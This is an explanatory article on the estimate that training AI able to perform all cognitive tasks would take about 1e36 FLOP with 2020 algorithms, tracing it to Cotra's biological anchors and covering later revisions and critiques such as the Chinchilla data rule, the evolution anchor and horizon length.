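# The Training Compute Needed to Automate All Cognitive Tasks: The 1e36 FLOP Estimate and Its Revisions

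## What the training requirement measures

The training requirement is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train artificial intelligence (AI) that can do every cognitive task people do for a living. It is used in forecasts that treat computing power as the main limit on AI progress and estimate when developers will have enough of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put the median requirement at about 1e36 operations, a 1 followed by 36 zeros, using only 2020 algorithms. Tom Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He based the figure on estimates that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew from comparisons with brains, genomes and evolution.

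### Operations, training runs and effective FLOP

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware performs it. In a training run, a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the network does well at some task. The size of the run is the total FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that researchers compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so two runs that are 3 OOMs apart differ by a factor of 1,000.

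For scale, Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* lists training compute of about 1e19 FLOP for GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, and about 2e23 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. The two networks were similar in size (117 million and 139 million parameters), so the difference of 4 OOMs came almost entirely from how their makers trained them. The largest run Davidson knew of in July 2022 was Google's language model PaLM, at about 3e24 FLOP; Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists it at 2.5e24. By the time of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the record was around 1e25.

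Compared with these, 1e36 FLOP is enormous. A single A100, a chip that companies commonly rented for AI work in 2022, does about 1e14 FLOP/s and would take about 300 trillion years to perform that many. Davidson also had an estimate from Drew Lohn of the think tank CSET that all the world's processors, including those in phones, could perform about 2e29 FLOP in a year at full capacity. Davidson thought this figure could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude. At that rate, 1e36 FLOP would take five million years.

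Developers do not have to get there with hardware alone, because algorithms improve as well. Effective FLOP are physical FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. GPT-3, for instance, took roughly 100 times as many FLOP to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson assumes that algorithms had meanwhile become about three times as efficient. In effective FLOP, then, GPT-3's run was about 300 times as large, or 2.5 OOMs. Written out in full:

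effective FLOP in a run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software multiplier

The software multiplier is 1 for the algorithms of the reference year. If it reached 1,000, a training run of 1e33 physical FLOP would meet a requirement of 1e36 FLOP.

### The frozen-algorithms question

The training requirement is the number of FLOP that a training run would need to produce AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, if progress in AI algorithms had stopped in 2020. Davidson calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this hypothetical, the field's experts are then given a vast supply of computing power and have about two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run.

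The years of preparation matter because nobody in 2020 had trained anything within ten orders of magnitude of 1e36 FLOP, and a first attempt at that size would probably have failed for reasons that had little to do with the amount of compute. Allowing time to prepare shifts the question to what the compute could achieve if used competently. It also makes the thought experiment slightly imprecise, since people who spend five years with that much computing power will learn things about training, and designing a run well is not clearly distinct from improving an algorithm.

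The requirement is a fixed target. Forecasting when it will be reached means estimating how fast effective FLOP will grow towards it, and whether anyone could afford it is a separate question. The reference year is a convention, but choosing a later one lowers the requirement for the same AI, because the algorithms start out better.

### Which tasks, and what "readily" means

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work, as well as parts of jobs that require a body. A plumber, for example, does cognitive work when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes, settling on a plan and deciding from second to second what to do with the wrench. Only the purely physical part of the job falls outside the definition. Automating all cognitive tasks is therefore harder than automating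 all remote work. AI that could do it could steer a capable robot through a plumbing job, although building the robot is a separate problem.

To speak of AI that performs 20% of cognitive tasks, one also needs a way to say how much each task counts. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020. For a task $T$,

$$w_T = \frac{\sum_i (\text{dollars person } i \text{ earns while doing } T)}{\sum_i (\text{dollars person } i \text{ earns})}$$

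Tasks are weighted by what people are paid to do them, so an hour of work paid at $100 counts five times as much as an hour paid at $20. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year. He concedes that the share is hard to measure and that the list of tasks keeps changing as new ones appear. These problems mainly affect the partial milestones, such as 20%. The weights hardly matter for AI that does everything, except that "about 100%" allows it to miss a few tasks that almost nobody is paid to do.

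An AI "readily" performs a task if organisations could profitably do the engineering and rearrange their work so that the AI can do it, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. An AI that can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format does not readily perform the task if producing the plan is most of the work. A task still counts if organisations could make the changes but choose not to, so regulation and habit can limit AI's effect on the economy without changing the training requirement.

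Cotra estimated the compute for a different kind of model. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that it would make economic growth about ten times faster if someone dropped it into the world of the day. It could have gaps in its abilities and be somewhat less capable than a human overall. Davidson's requirement is higher because his AGI cannot have such gaps.

Davidson's definition of AGI is also looser than Cotra's in that it allows either one system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model fits the second reading better. Yet Cotra's estimate is for training a single model, and Davidson ties the tasks AI can do to the size of the largest single training run. If several specialised systems, each trained with less compute, could together do all the tasks, the largest run might never need to be as big as the estimate implies. Davidson acknowledges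 this possibility, but the headline estimate does not account for it.

### Performing a task and automating it

By Davidson's definition, a system that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional is AGI even if the world has only enough hardware to run one copy of it. The summary that Open Philanthropy published makes this point in a footnote. But a single copy would automate almost nothing. It could check a contract in the morning and read an X-ray in the afternoon, but people would still do the rest of that work.

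Davidson says AI could readily automate a task only if there is enough runtime compute (the computation for running a trained model, as opposed to training it) to replace everyone who does that task. If humans write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. "AI can perform 100% of tasks" and "AI can automate 100% of tasks" are therefore separate milestones, and the training requirement belongs to the first. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the website for Davidson's model, describes the same input less precisely, as the "2022 FLOP required to automate all productive tasks".

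The looseness matters little at 1e36 FLOP. A four-month training run of that size (about 1e7 seconds) needs hardware that performs 1e29 effective FLOP/s. Davidson guesses that one AGI would need about 1e16 FLOP/s to run. If better algorithms help with running a model as much as with training it, the same hardware could run ten trillion copies, which is also the number Davidson reports. In his simulations, the two milestones are usually less than a year apart.

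If the training requirement is much lower, having enough compute to train AGI may not mean having enough to run the copies needed to automate all cognitive tasks. If the requirement were 1e28 FLOP and each copy still took the same compute to run, the hardware would support only 100,000 copies. Davidson notes that below about this level there may be too few AGIs to speed up research by much, let alone replace the world's workforce. Anyone who argues for a low training requirement has to pay more attention to runtime compute than he did.

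### What the number does in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson needed the requirement to estimate how many years would pass between the point when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it can readily automate all of them, a period he calls takeoff. For this he built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a simulation of the economy that the research group Epoch AI turned into code. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three core equations for calculating output from labour, capital and computing, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research.

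At each time step, the simulation multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and the software multiplier to get the effective FLOP in the largest training run. That total determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. If there is enough runtime compute, AI takes over those tasks in the three equations, output and research speed up, and the next training run is larger. In a simplified version of the model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output because people can move to the remaining half.

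The 1e36 estimate helps convert training compute into the share of tasks AI can do. An economic model can project what follows if AI does half of all tasks, but economics doesn't determine how large a training run that would take. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 1e36 effective FLOP corresponds to 100% of tasks and 1e32 to 20%. He interpolates for the shares in between and sets the thresholds slightly lower for tasks in AI research than for those in the rest of the economy. The difference between 1e32 and 1e36, 4 OOMs, is the effective FLOP gap. The training requirement sets the compute level for full automation, and the gap determines how far below that level AI starts to matter economically.

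Davidson tested how much each input affects the results by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. It ranked first partly because he gave it a wide range, so the ranking reflects uncertainty about the requirement as well as its effect on the results. The requirement still matters, though. In 10,000 simulations with random draws around a median requirement of about 1e36 FLOP, the median date for AI that could automate everything was 2043 and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. With a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, the median date was 2033 and the median takeoff lasted 1.7 years.

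A lower training requirement brings AGI earlier and also shortens takeoff. Davidson gives two reasons for the shorter takeoff. The first is that the requirement limits the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. PaLM's 3e24 FLOP is between 11 and 12 OOMs below 1e36, and the gap must be smaller than that because, in his judgment, the AI of 2022 was not close to performing 20% of tasks. If the requirement were 1e30, the limit would be less than 6 OOMs, and his best guess for the gap drops to 2 or 3. The second reason is that developers can enlarge a training run quickly by giving it a bigger fraction of existing chips, but only until they run out of chips to reassign. When AGI is easy to train, they reach the 20% mark with most of those chips still available, and can use them to automate the remaining tasks quickly. In *What a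 compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the report, Davidson adds that he found it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years in the model without a requirement of at least 1e38.

### Two founding assumptions

The training requirement exists only if some finite amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. That might be false. If the methods of 2020 lacked some ingredient that no amount of scale could supply, 1e36 would be an estimate of something that does not exist. As *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains, a forecaster using Davidson's framework can put some probability on the possibility that "no amount would be enough", but a point estimate such as 1e36 has to leave that possibility out.

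Davidson also assumes that better algorithms only reduce the amount of compute needed. The model treats every algorithmic advance as an increase in a software multiplier, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. AGI then comes from improving and scaling up the existing approach to machine learning, without the discovery of a new one. This assumption depends on the finite-amount premise. If researchers in 2030 found a method that could do something 2020 methods could not do with any amount of compute, no multiplier could convert between the two.

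Neither assumption covers data. Compute and software are the only inputs to AI development in the model, and Davidson lists the omission of data and training environments among its limitations. Cotra told Filan that her own forecast could similarly prove too early if the compute became affordable before the data and environments were ready. The 1e36 FLOP requirement assumes that developers would have useful data and environments throughout the training run.

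## The biological estimates behind the figure

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before Cotra did. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the brain performs, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. He later changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning in about 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Computers reached the power in Moravec's forecast in 2008, two years earlier than he had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow.

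These forecasts left out training. A computer that can run a network may be far too slow to train it. Training GPT-3 on the medium-sized machines that can run it would have taken tens to hundreds of years, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), her term for the growth-accelerating AI mentioned earlier. She made six estimates from biology, which she calls anchors, and combined them into one probability distribution.

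### From the brain to a network

Four of the anchors need a figure for the finished model's computing speed, which Cotra derived from the brain's. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had concluded that the brain probably does the equivalent of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The simplest way to reach a number in that range is to count synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 of them, each passes on a signal roughly once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP. Cotra's central estimate was 1e15 FLOP/s.

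Cotra then raised the estimate tenfold, to 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, because she expected artificial networks to use computation less efficiently than brains do. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words of text, in an example Epoch AI quotes from Cotra. The unit lets us compare a brain with a model that reads a thousand times faster.

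The factor of ten is a judgment, and the evidence for it is thin. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra also compared existing AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she thought the two were about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten asks "Impressive at what?", which is a fair objection because the two don't perform the same tasks.

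Cotra next estimated how many parameters a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have. Most networks use about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input (a forward pass). She expected a transformative model to make between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second. Ten a second would match a fighter pilot's reactions, and a few a second would be enough to read or speak at human speed if each pass handled one word. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She expected researchers to keep the count low where they could, because models with fewer parameters need less data, and settled on 3e14, which is close to the number of synapses in the human brain and about 1,700 times GPT-3's parameter count.

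### How much experience the network needs

Cotra calculates the training compute of such a network with one formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{0.8}$$

Here $F$ is the model's FLOP per subjective second, $P$ is its number of parameters, and $K$ is a constant of about 1,700. The term $K P^{0.8}$ is the number of data points needed to train the model. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point. When a model predicts the next word of a text, feedback comes almost at once, so $H$ is about a second. If the only way to tell whether a change to the model helped is to let it manage a project for a year, $H$ is a year.

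The exponent of 0.8 means that the amount of training data needed grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. It is a compromise between the proportional growth suggested by learning theory and the slower growth suggested by earlier experiments with language models. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points and does ten times as much computation on each, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute. An error of one OOM in model size therefore changes the estimated training requirement by nearly two OOMs.

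Cotra was most unsure about the horizon length, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She split the range into three parts, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and made each a separate anchor. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to 32 years.

### The six anchors

The table below lists Cotra's six anchors in order of training compute, using $F$ = 1e16. Each weight is her probability that the smallest sufficient training run needs roughly the compute that anchor predicts.

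| Anchor | How she calculates it | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds (32 years) × about 1,000 | 1e27, raised to 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $F H K P^{0.8}$ with $P$ = 3e14 and $H$ ≈ 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | $F H K P^{0.8}$ with $P$ = 7.5e8 and $H$ ≈ 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $F H K P^{0.8}$ with $P$ = 3e14 and $H$ ≈ 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
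| Neural network, long horizon | $F H K P^{0.8}$ with $P$ = 3e14 and $H$ ≈ 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s each | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, but Cotra's own text gives 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one.

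The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain doing 1e15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily." One reason was that existing systems needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that babies may be born knowing a good deal that a network would have to learn, such as what a face looks like. She then removed most of the probability from amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 1e28. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, since it implied that a company could have built TAI for between $30 million and $1 billion, but none had done so.

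The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed but replaces the number of parameters with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Evolution selected among genomes, which are short and develop into brains, rather than among individual brain connections, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours and that most of the human genome relates to other parts of the body, such as the kidneys.

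Cotra was doubtful too, partly because a network with so few parameters would have to do more than ten million FLOP per parameter each second, and nobody knew how to design one. She also checked the idea against a smaller problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. For an ordinary network with three billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, her formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which could explain why nobody had trained such a model. If the genome determined the amount of data, the same model would cost between two and three million dollars, and somebody probably would have trained it already. She kept a 10% weight on the anchor because the genome might still indicate how much of a network's training has to involve long horizons.

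To estimate evolution's computation, she multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at any moment and by the computation per second in a typical animal's nervous system. The typical animal is a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses. Nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 1e25 FLOP per second, slightly more than all living humans do.

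### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon network carries the most weight. With $P$ = 3e14, $P^{0.8}$ is about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points. Each lasts 8.8 hours, or 3.2e4 seconds, so the model has to go through 2.1e19 subjective seconds of experience, which is around 650 billion years. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second:

$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^{4}) \times (6.5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2 \times 10^{35} \text{ FLOP}$$

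This is about seven times Cotra's reported median of 3e34. The same arithmetic also overshoots her other medians, by a factor of 2 for the long horizon, 12 for the genome and 20 for the short horizon. This may be because she used a full probability distribution for each input, and when some of those distributions are skewed, the median of the result can differ from the product of the input medians. The mismatch is around one OOM, while the estimate's plausible values span more than ten.

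### Replacing the data rule

Cotra's exponent of 0.8 went out of date within two years. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. They found that the two should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. This is usually called the Chinchilla result, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it.

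The new rule replaces $K P^{0.8}$ with $20P$ in the formula. A network of 3e14 parameters then needs 6e15 data points, about nine times as many as before, and the medium-horizon total rises from 2e35 to 2e36 FLOP. The constant $K$ of 1,700 goes with the old exponent, so changing the exponent to 1 without also changing $K$ would wrongly multiply the original data requirement by 800.

The two rules agree for models of about 4 billion parameters. For smaller models, the Chinchilla rule requires less data than Cotra's, so the genome anchor hardly changes. The correction is large for the other three anchors only because they extrapolate to networks much bigger than any researchers had studied. The correction also applies a rule about predicting the next token to data points that last for hours, although Cotra's original rule required the same extrapolation.

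The Chinchilla result also gives a reason to lower the estimate. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, with about the same training compute, because it was trained on more data. An animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, so natural selection may have favoured larger brains than would be ideal with unlimited data. If so, a network could match the brain's abilities with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. A network with a third of the parameters would need a third of the data and do a third of the computation on each data point, which would cancel the ninefold increase. The corrected data rule therefore raises the requirement by about one OOM if the model has to be as large as Cotra assumed, but the Chinchilla result gives some reason to doubt that it does.

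### From six anchors to one median

Cotra charts the combined distribution without stating its median, but the median can be estimated from the weights. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the probability, and the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these" have another 35%. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at about 3e34 FLOP.

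The overlap between the anchors raises the median a little. If each anchor's estimate follows a bell curve on a scale of OOMs, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs around the median in the table, and "none of these" lies above everything else, the median of the mixture is about 1e35. It exceeds 3e34 mainly because a good part of the genome and short-horizon curves extends above that value, while "none of these" has no lower tail to offset this. Cotra's real curves are less regular, but the median isn't very sensitive to their width. Standard deviations of 2 or 4 OOMs give medians between 7e34 and 2e35.

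The same rough calculation also shows which of her choices matter.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Median (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 1e35 |
| Move 15 points of weight from the long horizon to the short | 4e33 |
| Move 15 points from the short horizon to the long | 3e36 |
| Raise "none of these" from 10% to 25%, reducing the rest in proportion | 3e36 |
| Cut evolution from 10% to 3%, sharing the difference among the other anchors | 4e34 |
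| Raise the evolution anchor itself from 1e41 to 1e47 | 1e35 |
| Use the Chinchilla data rule for the three network anchors | 7e35 |

A median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away that probability is. It therefore changes most when probability moves from above it to below it, as when a forecaster favours short horizons over long ones. Raising the compute estimate for an anchor already well above the median has almost no effect.

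Some drastic-looking changes to the weights cancel out for the same reason. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tried giving the genome anchor no weight and each of the others 20%, which quadruples the weight on lifetime learning but also doubles the weight on evolution. In the calculation above, this would lower the median requirement only to about 3e34. Alexander also changed several other assumptions, including how much developers would spend, and the median date for TAI moved from 2052 to about 2065. His 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adds that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network would barely change the forecast.

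### Whether brains are a guide to networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation is just as bad, and that it looks better only because we don't know how brains use computation or how the first human-level AI will use it.

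Yudkowsky cites Moravec's failed forecast as evidence against Cotra's approach. A defender of Cotra can answer that she, unlike Moravec, accounted for training. Yudkowsky accepts this point, but he thinks Moravec's deeper mistake was to assume that a machine would need as much computation as the brain, and Cotra still assumes something close to that.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, defended the emphasis on compute. The compute available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and he reads the evidence as showing that hardware has contributed more to past progress than human effort has. Researchers also tend to discover new methods once they have enough compute to test them. These points support treating compute as a main driver of progress, but they don't show that the brain is the right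 guide to how much is needed. Human-level ability could still take a thousand times more or less compute than the brain would suggest.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had challenged Shulman, drew a narrower conclusion from the exchange. Her argument assumes that researchers always find nearly the best algorithm for whatever compute they have. AI would then match the brain at the same level of compute if the brain also uses the best algorithm, and at a lower level if the brain uses a worse one. The biological figure would therefore be an upper limit on the compute AI needs. This is more defensible than treating the brain as a typical case, but Kosoy found parts of the premise suspicious, and an upper limit cannot justify a median estimate. The argument would also apply most naturally to the evolution anchor, which tries to count everything that went into making the brain.

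In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report distrusts comparisons of FLOP between brains and artificial networks, and would not be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has synapses. Artificial networks have less noise, perform sequential steps much faster and learn by backpropagation, a method brains may lack, which works out how each parameter contributed to an error. If a transformative model were 100 times smaller than Cotra assumed and also ran on 100 times less compute, her formula would give a total about 4,000 times lower, reducing the medium-horizon median from 3e34 to about 1e31 FLOP.

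Cotra made a modest check of the brain comparison against the AI systems of 2020. If the comparison is about right, those systems should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she found "not obviously inconsistent" with what they could do. If a network needed only 1% as many connections as the brain, the same systems should have been closer to small mammals in capability, and it is hard to say that the evidence of 2020 ruled this out.

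Her forecast of TAI around 2050 now looks too late to most people who follow the subject, but they disagree about whether the brain comparison caused the error. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors have held up well and that she mainly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part of such a forecast and that she got it "seriously wrong". The date alone can't settle this, because either overestimating the compute requirement or underestimating algorithmic progress would make a forecast too late.

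### Disputes over the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor has attracted a lot of criticism for an anchor with only 10% of the weight. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the main objections and, where possible, their effects on the estimate. Several critics think the estimate is too low because Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Jennifer Lin argues that rerunning evolution would also require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs for selection to work on, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world. She expects the environment to take up a significant share of the total compute but doesn't give a figure.

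Estimates of the compute needed to simulate the environment differ widely. Nuño Sempere estimates between 5e27 FLOP and 4e29 or more, which is negligible next to the evolutionary anchor's 1e41. A blogger called meanderingmoose gets 1e60 by simulating the Earth down to its molecules. The difference comes from how much detail evolution needs, which nobody knows. A reply in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* suggests giving each human-sized creature its own graphics card, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. Ten billion cards at 5e14 FLOP/s come to 5e24 FLOP/s, half of what Cotra allows for all the animals' brains. That would fit Lin's guess of a significant share and raise the anchor by less than a factor of two.

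Ege Erdil has a different reason for thinking the anchor is too low. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. If most planets like Earth never produce it, Earth was lucky, and the computation evolution used here underestimates what is typically needed to produce intelligence. Adjusting for this selection effect is called an anthropic correction. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that it would raise the anchor by up to 6 OOMs, to a maximum of 1e47.

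Erdil also estimated an upper limit from physics. He calculated how much computation the energy Earth has received from the Sun could support at the theoretical maximum efficiency, and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with more realistic efficiencies. They got 6e40 assuming that living things compute as efficiently as the human brain, and 2e40 using the efficiency of the whole human body. Most organisms are probably less efficient, so they treat both figures as upper limits. Both are slightly below Cotra's 1e41. The calculation is a useful check on her nematode-based estimate, but it has no bearing on the anthropic correction, because it only limits how much computation took place on Earth. Erdil's point is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth with unusually little computation.

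Other critics think the anchor is too high, or at least deserves less weight. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would cut its weight to 3% because evolution is such an inefficient way to search. Cotra agrees with much of this. Animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and whether an animal survives to reproduce is a very noisy measure of its intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet it is more capable than the first jellyfish. Cotra still left the anchor at 1e41, partly to make up for things she had not counted, such as the precursors of neurons.

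Hobbhahn's objection affects the median more than Erdil's, even though it sounds milder. Cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3% lowers the median by a factor of two or three, while raising the anchor by 6 orders of magnitude barely changes it. Erdil's correction matters more for the upper end of the estimate. Cotra's 90% confidence that some anchor will prove sufficient rests on evolution as the fallback, and that confidence is harder to justify if rerunning evolution would usually fail at 1e41 FLOP.

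### Subjective weights

Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* calls the distribution over training requirements the "most subjective factor" in Cotra's forecast. Cotra likewise writes that the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

She set these probabilities from the top down. She first gave a 10% probability that TAI would need more compute than evolution used, and said she could understand an answer of 25% but not 50%. Next she gave an 80% probability that a long-horizon network, or something needing less compute, would be enough, though she allowed that a reasonable person might say one third. She then divided up the 80%, giving the largest share to the medium horizon because she thought researchers could probably avoid needing year-long data points but might not get them down to seconds or minutes.

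The answers that Cotra herself considers reasonable lead to very different medians. Putting 25% probability on "none of these" gives a median of about 3e36 in the rough calculation above. If the long-horizon hypothesis and all those requiring less compute together received only one third of the probability, the median would be well above 1e38. Someone who shares the reviewer's doubts about brain size could just as easily arrive at a median several orders of magnitude below 1e35. The 1e35 figure is a fair summary of what Cotra believed in 2020 rather than a measurement.

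Alexander's experiment suggests that the median changes little even when the anchors are reweighted substantially. But the six anchors are not fully independent. The three network anchors and the genome anchor have 75% of the weight, and all four use the same estimate of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. If that estimate is wrong, all four are wrong in the same direction, and changing the weights among them won't correct the error.

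## How long a task the model must learn from

Cotra's three network anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computing speed and the same parameter count. They differ only in horizon length, which is how long it takes a model to get useful feedback while it learns. That difference alone makes their medians range from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

### What the horizon measures

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes Cotra's definition of effective horizon length. It is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with some fixed confidence, whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. Cotra measures this data in subjective seconds. The horizon is longer when an action's consequences take a long time to appear, when the results are noisy, or when the most important situations are rare.

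Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is different from its horizon. A context of a million tokens holds about as much text as a person could read in two days without stopping. But a model trained to predict the next token gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is still about a second.

The length of task a trained model can complete also differs from these measures, because it describes what the model can do rather than how it learned. A model might complete a week-long task after learning only from feedback that came within seconds, just as a pupil who has practised only short sums can add up a long column of figures.

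Even in next-word prediction, the model learns some things that have a horizon longer than a second. Cotra gives the example of a novel, whose characters have to keep the same names and descriptions throughout.

In Go, the only certain feedback is the result, which comes after around 200 moves. A program that learned from results alone would have a horizon of at least one game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead at each move and trained its network to predict the moves that search rated best, which gave it feedback at every move. The horizon therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

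The horizon only needs to measure how much more experience one problem takes than another to give equally good evidence about whether a small change to the model helped. The constant $K$ in Cotra's formula already accounts for the repetition needed to rule out luck. For example, if a new version of a Go program beats the old one 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 games to distinguish this from luck. One game is therefore weak evidence about a small change to the program, but one predicted word is just as weak for a language model.

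Running a company for a year has a horizon of at least a year if the only score is the final profit, and a longer one if luck has a large effect on profit. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the horizon for running a company up to eight orders of magnitude above that for balancing a pole on one's hand. The researcher adds, in the discussion below the post, that people learning to run a company probably get much of their feedback on timescales far shorter than months. For example, a customer may complain about a mistake the same afternoon. The length of the job sets the horizon only if nothing that happens before the end provides useful feedback.

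### What a longer horizon costs

Training compute in Cotra's formula is proportional to the horizon. A month has 2.6 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from 10 seconds to a month multiplies the compute by 260,000, or a little over 5 OOMs. Going from one second to one year adds 7.5 OOMs. The table applies the formula to the brain-sized network from the previous section, which uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and has 3e14 parameters.

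| Horizon | OOMs above one second | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 7e30 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 7e31 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 2e34 |
| 1 day | 4.9 | 6e35 |
| 1 month | 6.4 | 2e37 |
| 1 year | 7.5 | 2e38 |

By this arithmetic, a requirement of 1e36 FLOP corresponds to a horizon of about two days. Cotra expects a network with year-long horizons would need to run thousands of forward passes per second, because training would otherwise take too long. Running faster than real time wouldn't reduce the total compute, since each subjective second would still require the same amount.

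### The case for long horizons

Cotra's main argument for long horizons concerns learning itself. It has five premises, the last of which she treats as an open question:

1. AI that can replace people across the economy has to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.
2. Standard training algorithms learn far less efficiently than people, and researchers are unlikely to write one that closes the gap.
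3. Training therefore has to produce a model that has its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning.
4. To find out which of two models learns better, one has to watch both of them learn something difficult, which might take months or years of experience.
5. These long episodes account for most of the cost of training.

In 2020, there was good evidence that standard algorithms learned inefficiently, since AlphaStar and GPT-3 had both needed many lifetimes of experience. The main algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, had been in use for decades, and the amount of experience it needed had not fallen much.

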